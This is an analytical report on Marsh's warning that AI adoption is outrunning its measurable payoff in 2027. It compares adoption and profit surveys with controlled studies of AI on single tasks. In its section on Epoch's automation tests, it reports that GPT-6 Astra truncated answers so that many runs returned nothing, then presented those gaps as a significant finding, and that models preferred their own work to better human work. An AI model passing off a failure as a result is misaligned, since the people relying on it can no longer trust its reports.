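# Marsh's Warning That AI Adoption Is Outrunning Its Payoff: The AI Productivity Gap as a Business Risk for 2027

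## What Marsh said in November 2026

The AI productivity gap is the difference between how widely companies use artificial intelligence and how much they measurably gain from it. On 24 November 2026, the trade publication *Insurance Business* reported that Marsh, an insurance broker and consultancy, sees this gap as the defining business risk of 2027. *Marsh flags AI productivity gap as 2027's defining business risk* (Rosanes, 2026) summarizes the reasoning: companies are using more AI, a measurable payoff remains elusive, and geopolitics is "narrowing the window".

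Adoption here means the use of AI by a company or its staff. Surveys differ on how much use counts, so a company where one team occasionally tries a chatbot and a company that runs its whole claims department on AI may both qualify as adopters. Productivity is output per hour worked. Payoff is a gain from AI that shows in a company's revenue, costs or profit.

A company can adopt AI without becoming more productive or profitable. Suppose a consultancy employs 20 people, who each work 40 hours a week and write ten client reports, at four hours a report. The company buys an AI tool, everyone uses it, and a report now takes three hours. But clients order no more reports than before, and each employee spends the ten saved hours on meetings and extra revisions. The company still sells 200 reports a week for 800 hours of paid work, so its output per hour is the same. Its fees and wages are also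 unchanged, so its profit falls by the price of the software.

If clients did want more reports, the same staff could write about 267 a week, and productivity would rise by a third. But the company might still earn no more than before if rivals buy the same tool and competition pushes the price of a report down by a quarter, since 267 reports would then bring in about as much as 200 did.

AI may also have a payoff that the company can't measure. The extra revisions might keep a client who would otherwise have left, but that client's fee would not appear in the company's accounts as a return on AI. So "no measurable payoff" can mean either that AI has earned nothing or that the company cannot tell what it has earned, and these problems need different remedies.

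### Who Marsh is

Marsh arranges insurance for companies and advises them on risk. It also arranges reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy), advises employers and investors on staff benefits and investments, and runs a management consultancy. Marsh reported annual revenue of $27 billion, more than 95,000 staff, and clients in 130 countries in its April 2026 press release, *Cyber risk tops the global people risk agenda*.

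These services used to have separate names. In January 2025 the parent company, then called Marsh McLennan, listed four businesses: Marsh, Guy Carpenter, Mercer and Oliver Wyman. By January 2026 it had announced that it was changing its brand to Marsh, and most of the group has followed. Guy Carpenter, the reinsurance broker, is now Marsh Re, the name at the top of its *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026). Mercer, the benefits and investment adviser, now calls itself Marsh on its website. Oliver Wyman, the management consultancy, still uses its own name but describes itself as a Marsh business.

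The renaming complicates the November claim a little, because a statement by "Marsh" could now come from the insurance brokers, the investment advisers who were Mercer until recently, or the whole group. Each has different clients and risks in mind.

Marsh also earns money from the problem it describes. In August 2026 Oliver Wyman (2026) announced that it had joined the AI developer Anthropic's partner network for firms that help companies use its Claude models. On 20 November, four days before the reports on the productivity gap, Cueto (2026) reported in *Marsh’s Oliver Wyman to buy Synpulse in AI consulting push* that Oliver Wyman would buy the technology consultancy Synpulse, with closing expected in early 2027. The combined business will offer strategy and technology advice to insurers, banks and wealth managers. A firm that sells help with AI benefits when clients believe that AI pays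 off only with the right help. Marsh's claim may still be true, but this interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell such help. Marsh also has some experience as a buyer of AI. Sellers (2026) reported in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs as AI reshapes its back office* that AI is changing the company's own back office.

### The source of the claim and the word "defining"

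The claim is public through press reports, but the headline and summary in *Insurance Business* do not name a Marsh publication as its source. The most likely source is Marsh's *Economic and market outlook* for 2027, written for investors. It credits Christopher Coppock, who heads geopolitical and economic risk analysis in Marsh's credit business, the economists Rupert Watson and Shweta Singh, and the investment specialist Max Becker. Its subjects for 2027 include the returns on AI, geopolitics and inflation driven by energy prices, and the press reports cover similar subjects. That overlap is the only evidence linking the outlook to the claim, so the connection is tentative.

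In their online summary of the outlook, the four argue that most companies have stopped asking whether to adopt AI and now ask where it can deliver "practical, measurable value". They call the move from adoption to "scaled monetisation", which means earning money from AI across a whole business, "the defining AI story for the year ahead". This is related to the "AI productivity gap", but they do not use that phrase or rank business risks.

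Marsh uses "defining" to describe a story about AI, which is a much weaker claim than calling something the defining risk for business. The payoff question could easily be the most important development in AI next year while a cyberattack or a recession remained the bigger danger to most companies. *Insurance Business* printed "defining business risk" in its headline without quotation marks, and if the outlook is the source, a headline writer probably condensed Marsh's wording. It is safer to credit the phrase to *Insurance Business* and the general worry to Marsh.

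Marsh expects the US economy to grow at its trend rate in 2027 and thinks faster growth is more likely than slower. It also expects strong earnings and optimism about AI to support share prices in developed markets. Earnings at the large US companies in the S&P 500 grew by more than 30% in 2026 and are forecast to grow by about 20% over the next twelve months. Marsh's main worry is whether earnings can keep pace with share prices that are already high.

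That is a risk to investors. It differs from the risk to a company that has bought AI tools and gained nothing from them, but the two are connected. Marsh asks whether growth can pass from the makers of chips and other AI infrastructure to cloud companies, which rent out computing power and would need to turn AI into revenue and spare cash. Much of that revenue has to come from ordinary companies, which will presumably not keep paying indefinitely for AI that shows no return.

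Marsh's companion paper for investors, *Themes and opportunities 2027*, contains no special warning about productivity either. It looks three to five years ahead and beyond, and lists six themes: AI, electrification, scarce commodities, rival geopolitical blocs, safe investments and adaptation to physical climate risk. Its advice on AI is to invest across the whole chain of suppliers and users while watching for overpriced shares and for too much money in too few companies.

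### What the claim contains

The November statement makes four claims that need different kinds of evidence. Counting users can show whether adoption is rising, once someone has defined what counts as use. It is harder to check the claim that a measurable payoff is elusive, because companies would have to know what their results would have been without AI.

The claim about geopolitics is causal. It presumably means that conflict, trade barriers or costlier energy shorten the "window", the time a company has to earn back what it spends on AI. In the outlook, though, Marsh treats AI and geopolitics as two separate special topics. On geopolitics, it argues that single events tend to move share prices only a little or only briefly, while a long period of tension can do substantial damage through defence spending, trade, energy prices and interest rates. In a 2026 Marsh survey, 75.1% of asset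 owners expected geopolitical risk to have a significant influence on their portfolio decisions over the coming year. Nothing in that summary ties these effects to the time companies have to make AI pay. Marsh has also discussed responses to such conditions other than delay. In *Organizations risk decision paralysis amid global geopolitical shifts* (2026), the announcement of its political risk report, it urged clients to treat the upheaval as a spur to expand.

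Finally, calling one risk the main risk of 2027 requires comparing it with all the others. Someone could accept everything above about adoption, payoff and geopolitics and still rank war or cybercrime first. Marsh does take part in exercises that cover many kinds of risk, including its *Global Risks Report 2026*, but the *Insurance Business* summary gives no method for this ranking.

A second article, which *Insurance Business* published later the same day for insurers in Asia and the Pacific, makes the ranking look even less certain. *Marsh warns AI payoff gap, energy costs and geopolitics will squeeze APAC* (Rosanes, 2026) presents the AI payoff gap as one of three pressures and does not single it out, although the same journalist wrote both articles, apparently from the same material.

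The regional version also differs on the payoff, with Rosanes describing the effect of AI on earnings as "limited", a firmer statement than "elusive". "Limited" suggests that somebody has looked at the results and found a small effect, while an elusive payoff may be large but badly measured.

The other addition is energy-driven inflation, which according to the summary is narrowing the options of Asia-Pacific insurers. The outlook partly supports this. Marsh expects inflation to stay above target in most major economies, mainly because of high energy prices after the conflict in the Middle East. However, it attributes Japan's inflation to wage growth and AI-related demand, and it expects inflation in China to remain very low. If Marsh is right, energy-driven inflation will affect some of the region's insurers more than others.

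### How the view developed

People at Marsh's consultancies had been making a version of this argument for almost three years. In January 2024 the Oliver Wyman Forum, the consultancy's think tank, presented a study of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The study surveyed 25,000 people in 16 countries in June and November 2023. Oliver Wyman's *Unprecedented Generative AI Use Does Not Guarantee Quick Productivity Gains* (2024) reported that more than half of employees already used generative AI at work. In India 83% used it at least weekly, compared with fewer than half in North America and Europe. Productivity had not necessarily risen as a result, and John Romeo, the Forum's chief executive, spoke of an "AI productivity disconnect".

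Up to 20% of employees who reported no productivity gain blamed company guidelines and poor AI output that they had to review and edit. Training may also have been a factor. Among white-collar employees, 80% wanted more or better AI training, and 64% said they were getting any. These answers are self-reported, with no measurement of output, and describe the chatbots of 2023, so they are weak evidence about the systems companies use now.

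Oliver Wyman predicted in the same announcement that the full productivity gains of generative AI were six to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2034. On that timetable, a gap between adoption and payoff in 2027 is roughly what companies should expect. It would be a serious risk mainly for companies that had budgeted for a quicker return or could not wait.

By early 2026 the group's advice had shifted towards work redesign, which means changing who does which steps of a job, and in what order, so that AI's help changes the result. Mercer surveyed nearly 12,000 executives, human resources (HR) leaders, investors and employees for its *Global Talent Trends 2026*. Its president, Pat Tomlinson, said a true return on AI depends on deliberately redesigning work. In January Mercer also reported that only about a third of top executives thought their workforce was equipped to combine human and AI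 abilities well. Over the previous two years, the share of employees who feared losing their job to AI had risen from 28% to 40%.

Marsh then published its *People Risks* study in April 2026. It had surveyed more than 4,500 HR and risk professionals in 26 markets during October and November 2025 about risks arising from an organisation's workforce. In its announcement, Marsh suggested that the most significant AI threat "may be" the difficulty of turning heavy spending into productivity, innovation and better performance. Forty percent of respondents were concerned that their organisations were adopting AI without adequate training. Ravin Jesuthasan, who leads Mercer's work on transformation, warned against treating AI as a simple add-on to existing processes.

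This is the clearest forerunner of the November claim, but respondents ranked poor understanding of cyber threats first, followed by labour shortages, shortages of technology skills and employees' financial insecurity. Reluctance to adopt AI was also among the leading risks, which is almost the opposite complaint because it concerns too little use of AI. The study also covers only workforce risks and records the worries of HR and risk staff, few of whom would know how AI had affected their company's profit.

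In September, Lisay (2026) reported in *AI is making clients' employees busier* a further warning from Marsh that most employers introduce AI on a mistaken assumption about cognitive load, the mental effort that work demands. So by the autumn Marsh had blamed the missing gains on training, job design and overloaded staff, all of which employers can address. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the one from April 2026 lists geopolitics, which employers cannot control, as a cause.

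## How many companies use AI and how many see it in their profits

In autumn 2026 a quarter of US businesses told the government that they used AI, while more than half of the US businesses in a sample from the spending platform Ramp were paying for it. In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey a few months earlier, almost nine in ten respondents said that their organisation used AI regularly. All of these figures can be right, because they cover different companies and have different thresholds for what counts as use. The size of the AI productivity gap depends a good deal on which figure is used to measure adoption.

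### What counts as use

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did. The Bureau then broadened the question, and the figure rose to about 18%.

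The old question, which Willison reproduced in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), covered AI used "in producing goods or services", while the replacement covers a company's use of AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered no in October 2025 and yes in December. In a Federal Reserve research note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculated that the change raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where companies presumably use AI more in the office than on the production line.

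Under the broader wording, the Census Bureau's results show the share of all US businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, as compiled by the small consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of that rise came after the spring. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17% and 20% in the months up to May.

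In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again because an executive order by President Trump had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have had little effect on the headline figure, though it may have confused some respondents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share who did not know at 13.9%, up from 10% or 11% in late 2025, but nobody has established that the renaming caused the increase.

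Other surveys define AI use more broadly. For *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. A firm counted as a user if it ticked any of several technologies, including text generation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 41% ticked text generation.

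*Firm Data on AI* also shows how widely estimates of AI use among UK firms vary. Its survey of executives put the share at 71%, while the official Management and Expectations Survey put it at 9% for 2023 and the Institute of Directors at 49% for 2025. AI spread quickly in those years, but growth can't easily explain all of the difference, since the executives' figure rose by only ten points during 2025, from 61%.

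AI adoption can also be measured by what companies buy. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Purchase data avoid the faulty memories and wishful answers that can distort companies' own reports, but they include unused subscriptions and miss free chatbots. Ramp's customers may also be more eager to buy software than other businesses are. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis presents what appear to be the same data in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but its introduction refers to "more than half of all businesses", which is too broad a claim to base on one company's customers.

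### Firms, workers and hours

Estimates of AI use depend as much on whether a survey counts employers, workers or hours as on the question it asks. In a hypothetical town, nine shops employ ten people each and a hospital employs 210. Only the hospital uses AI, so 10% of the town's employers use it, but 70% of its workers have an employer that does. If a third of the hospital's staff use AI themselves, they make up 23% of the town's workers. If each of them uses it for two hours of a 40-hour week, AI plays a part in about 1% of the hours worked in the town.

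The United States resembles this town. According to Allen, about 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. These large firms are also the most likely to use AI. Willison averaged six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of them used it, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

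The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Allen compares the Census result with the American part of the executive survey, in which firms that use AI employ 78% of the labour force. He thinks the gap between 18% and 78% is probably due mainly to differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis. The working paper suggests that weighting explains less of the gap than he thinks. Counting by employees raises the Census figure only to 32%, which leaves 46 points for other causes, likely including the list of technologies. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

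Surveys of workers give even lower figures. In November 2025, about 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. American employees surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* reported using AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week, less than 5% of a 40-hour week.

| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% | Late October 2026 |
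| US firms on a similar question, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI | 56% | September 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% | November 2025 |
| US workers whose employer uses some form of AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| US working hours that involve AI, assuming a 40-hour week | Under 5% | December 2025 |
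| People worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI | 89% | May and June 2026 |

The share of working hours spent using AI bears most directly on the payoff. If people produce 30% more while using AI, and they use it for 4.5% of the working week, total output rises by about 1.4%. A company could use AI in every department and benefit from it, yet still struggle to distinguish a gain that small from ordinary changes in its sales.

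### McKinsey's 37% and Fortune's 80%

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered between 4 May and 8 June. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. More than a third of respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, so the results reflect big business far more closely than the average firm.

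In this survey, 37% of respondents said AI had some positive effect on their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit). The figure in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025) was 39%, and McKinsey treats the two as essentially the same. The answers of the 552 people who took part in both years followed the same pattern as everyone else's, so a change in who responded probably isn't hiding a trend.

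Only about 6% of respondents (92 people) attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also called its value significant. This share was also unchanged from 2025. At a company with $10 million in operating profit, 5% would be $500,000.

Yet 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. Dan Tinkoff, a senior partner at McKinsey, calls the gap between individual gains and the effect on companies a striking finding of the year.

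On 16 November 2026, eight days before the reports on Marsh, *Fortune* published Loran's (2026) commentary *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*. It said that 80% of employees say AI makes them more productive while 37% of organisations see any effect on EBIT, and linked to McKinsey's survey as the source.

The 80% figure for "employees" mostly reflects how senior people feel about their own use of AI. McKinsey put the question only to the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own work. Of these, 654 held top executive posts, another 424 were executives or senior managers, and only 195 were individual contributors, who manage nobody. The answers were similar at every level, which is somewhat reassuring, but 195 people spread over many countries and industries are too few to show much about employees in general.

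Loran also concludes that nearly two in three organisations have gained nothing financially from the value that people feel, which goes further than the survey's findings. Roughly four in ten respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, service operations or manufacturing said it had cut costs there, usually by 10% or less. Respondents who saw no effect on company-wide EBIT also reported financial effects in particular departments. A modest warehouse saving is easy to miss in a large group's accounts.

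The 80% and the 37% would differ even if nothing were going wrong. Someone who saves ten minutes a day can truthfully say that AI has made them more productive, but an effect on EBIT has to be large enough for someone to notice it in the company's profit and trace it to AI. Many companies may not be trying to trace such effects. The respondents with the largest gains were twice as likely as the rest to say that their organisation had a defined process for measuring AI's effects. Measurement may help companies find gains, or companies that already have gains may be more willing to measure them.

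### What executives report about productivity and jobs

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were gloomier than McKinsey's respondents. Asked about the previous three years, 89% said AI had made no difference to labour productivity at their own firm, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. If every firm that reported an effect on productivity was among the 69% that use AI, only about one in six firms using AI saw such an effect.

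The paper also converts these answers into an average. Executives could report a large effect (more than 5% in either direction), a small effect, or none. The researchers counted large effects as 7.5% and small ones as 2.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. This average is rough because it depends heavily on the assigned values, but no reasonable values would produce a big gain when 89% of the answers were "no impact".

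McKinsey's survey found that 37% saw an effect, compared with only 11% in *Firm Data on AI*, partly because McKinsey's respondents work for larger organisations, which have gone further with AI. The two surveys also measure different things. *Firm Data on AI* defines productivity as the volume of sales per employee. A company that cancels a software subscription because its programmers can now build the same tool with AI will raise its EBIT without selling more per employee. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase for this reason. Timing may also matter a little, since the executives in *Firm Data on AI* answered several months earlier and were describing a three-year period that began around the launch of ChatGPT.

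The Census Bureau's results on jobs match what the executives reported. Tabarrok reports that in the bureau's supplement of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had reduced it.

Executives expect larger effects over the next three years, predicting that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3%. Even so, 60% of firms across the four countries expect no effect on productivity in that period. US employees, who answered the same questions, expect a gain of 0.9% and think AI will increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

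It is hard to say whether to believe these forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives on their panels have been good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Businesses have also become good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed, summarizing research from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But the effects of AI seem harder to predict. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. A year later, 14% said that it had.

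### Gallagher's happier companies

The insurance broker Gallagher, a competitor of Marsh, published a survey with much more positive results in February 2026. Eighty-two percent of organisations said AI was already having a positive effect on revenue, and 86% saw a positive effect on employee productivity. Nearly two-thirds were measuring their return on investment, and they expected it to take an average of 28 months for the benefits to outweigh the upfront costs.

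A company can truthfully report that AI has raised its revenue before it has recovered what it spent. Suppose it spends $2.8 million on an AI system that brings in an extra $100,000 a month. After a year, it has gained $1.2 million but is still $1.6 million short of recovering its costs, and it will break even only after 28 months. If it charged the whole cost to the first year, AI would reduce that year's EBIT, and the company would count among Gallagher's 82% but not McKinsey's 37%.

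This explains part of the difference, but Gallagher's respondents also seem to be an unusual group. Fifty-nine percent said their organisation had reduced its headcount or planned to, whereas hardly any firms in the Census survey had cut jobs because of AI. Gallagher included future plans, which raises its number, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Gallagher's account gives no sample size, and the question about revenue did not ask how large the effect was, so I would not rely much on the 82%. The 28-month figure is more useful because it indicates how long companies that track their returns expect to wait for them, though it does not show that any company has earned those returns.

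On that timetable, a company that began in January 2025 would break even around May 2027. So even companies whose plans go well could spend part of 2027, the year Marsh warns about, without a return. Oliver Wyman's 2024 forecast implied a much longer wait, with the full gains six to ten years away.

### Who is asking, and compared with what

Lisa Quest, who runs Marsh's UK business, and the head of the CBI, the British employers' organisation, co-chaired the taskforce behind the CBI's *The adoption decade*. Oliver Wyman also worked on it. The taskforce describes AI use in Britain as "broad but selectively deep" and sees a widening gap in returns between leaders and laggards within the same industry.

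This claim is more specific than saying the payoff is elusive. If it is correct, some companies are already earning good returns while their competitors earn little, and an average would hide both. McKinsey's 6% is consistent with this. But the taskforce attributes the difference to execution, meaning leadership, preparation and disciplined implementation, which is what consultancies sell. Its members included the consultancy Accenture and the outsourcing company Capita. McKinsey has the same interest, since two of the people who wrote up its survey lead QuantumBlack, its AI business. This interest is a better reason to doubt the explanations than the numbers, because a firm that wanted only to promote AI would be unlikely to publicize that 37% has stayed flat.

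The choice of respondents can also bias a survey. For its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders who were directly involved in their companies' AI projects. These leaders know the projects best, but their reputations also depend on them. The central banks behind much of the NBER paper have no AI services to sell, and their panels aim to represent firms in general. The 11% is therefore the best available figure for how many ordinary companies have gained from AI, although it is already about a year old.

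No survey here has a proper comparison group, so executives can only guess how their companies would have done without AI. Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't would not solve this, because the users were often doing better to begin with. In the UK data, Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, also warns that McKinsey's 37% is not a causal estimate.

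### Whether the gap is closing

By the available counts, the gap between AI use and its effect on profits widened during 2026. The share of US businesses using AI grew by about two-fifths between November 2025 and early October 2026. In McKinsey's survey, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond trials to scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, rose from 27% to 40%. The share reporting any effect on EBIT did not rise.

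Profits from AI could be growing even if the share of companies reporting them is flat. McKinsey's headline question only separates companies with some gain from companies with none, so the 37% would not change if a company's gain from AI doubled from 1% of EBIT to 2%.

Rapid adoption also temporarily widens the gap by itself. If a return takes 28 months, a company that started in November 2025 counts as a user immediately but should not expect a return before March 2028. Established users also keep adding to their costs. Sixty percent of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, and a fifth say running costs already limit how much they use it.

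A better test would follow the same kind of company for several years and ask the same question each time. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so by the end of 2027 we should know whether executives are getting the 1.4% they predicted or now expect it later.

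## What AI does to the speed and quality of single tasks

AI speeds up many tasks in experiments, and in 2026 it finished a few very large ones in days. This suggests that companies' low returns on AI are not simply due to AI doing little for the work itself. If they were, the remedies that Marsh and others propose, such as training and work redesign, would be mostly wasted. But AI's effect differs hugely from task to task, and the people who do the work often misjudge it.

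### How to tell what AI contributed

If output rises after a company gives its staff an AI tool, the company cannot assume that the tool caused the whole rise. The work may have been easier that month, or the most capable staff may have been the first to try the tool. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which tasks or workers get AI. The two groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from AI.

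Few companies assign new software at random, but many introduce it one team at a time, and economists can treat such a staggered rollout almost like a randomized trial. Suppose two support teams each resolve 100 customer problems a day. Team A gets AI in March and by April resolves 120 a day, while Team B, still without it, resolves 105. Something other than AI must have helped Team B, and it presumably helped Team A too, so the fair comparison is between 120 and 105, a gain of about 14% instead of 20%. This method fails if the teams' results would have diverged anyway, for example because the manager gave the tool first to new recruits who were about to improve with practice.

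Asking workers how much time AI saves them is much cheaper, but like the executives in the company surveys, they can only guess how they would have done without it.

### Customer support

In the best-known study of a staggered rollout, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined the introduction of an AI assistant to 5,179 customer support agents. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, reports that newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the assistant did little for the most skilled and experienced. The average hides such differences, since the same figure would result if half the agents gained nothing and the other half gained about 28%.

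*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gives the likely reason. The earlier assistant seems to have passed on the practices of the more capable agents, who had little to learn from it. At Alibaba, generative AI even appeared to disrupt the way top performers worked. A manager who gives everyone the same tool may therefore see newcomers improve and top performers get slightly worse.

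Accounts of the effect on quality differ. *Empowering Business Transformation* reports that customers were happier, staff turnover fell, and newer agents in particular got better at resolving problems. *Generative AI in Action*, which cites a later version of the study, reports little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved. Both may be right, since an improvement among newer agents can be too small to change the average much. In both accounts, agents worked faster without serving customers worse.

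The study first appeared in 2023, so its assistant is old by current standards. It made suggestions to a human worker, whereas a current AI agent might handle many of the same conversations alone. The 14% gain is best read as evidence that even early tools sped up ordinary work. Customer support also suits AI unusually well because support workers can use the assistant all day. Most employees use AI for only a small part of the week, so a similar gain during that time would add much less to their total output.

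### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The most surprising result comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran with 16 software developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on mature open-source projects, whose code is public, and had an average of five years' experience on them. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

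The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, is 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the result, including the projects' size and strict quality standards. Experience probably matters too. Someone who has worked on a program for five years knows a great deal about it that nobody has written down, and an AI tool lacks that knowledge. The top customer support agents were in a similar position, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers.

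The developers may have felt faster because working with AI took less effort, and they mistook less effort for less time. This error matters for surveys of the AI productivity gap because people whom AI had slowed down could also say they felt more productive, as McKinsey's respondents did. The METR trial doesn't show that those respondents were wrong.

### What newer tools changed

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that write and run code on their own. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. This time, those ten took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

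This appears to be a large improvement for the returning developers, from a clear slowdown of 19% to a probable speed-up of 18%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes their estimate as "essentially unchanged", but that looks like a misreading of the sign. However, both of the new intervals include zero, so the experiment alone cannot rule out that AI had no effect.

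METR thinks the true effect is larger than its estimates because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

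Another developer admitted to holding back jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. This can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that AI cuts from 20 hours each to two. AI would reduce the total from 80 hours to 44, or by 45%, but a trial that left out the two long tasks would show no effect. The real distortion was probably much smaller, since METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

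Agents also made it harder to record time. Some developers did something unrelated while an agent worked on a task, and it is unclear how much of that time should count toward the agent's task. METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks they had predicted it would speed up a lot. Developers therefore seem to have some sense of where AI helps, even if they exaggerate how much. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, but that figure is partly luck because it is the highest of 57 estimates, each based on only about 14 tasks.

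An ordinary company faces the same difficulty as METR. Once its best staff refuse to work without AI, it loses the comparison group it could have used to judge what AI is worth. Wider adoption can therefore make the payoff harder to measure even as the payoff grows.

### What AI agents can finish alone

While trials of this kind measure how much AI helps a person, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace one. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

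Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant Epoch could safely hand over the task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard AI benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

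A model can score 82% and still fail most tasks, because a piece of work usually has to meet all its requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about one time in seven. At 65%, it would do so about one time in 75. Real failures are less random, because models tend to meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, leaving the most difficult part to the person who takes over.

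In October, GPT-6 Astra failed at running a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. That same month, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow. In the November tests of research work, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a company can't easily solve the problem by having the same model check its work.

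Models did much better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks. A company that chooses one to save money may see smaller gains than the best results suggest.

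Epoch is one small research organisation with high standards, and it used only 11 tasks, but tests on other kinds of work agree with its findings. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of long office projects in which the relevant facts are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every requirement on just 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

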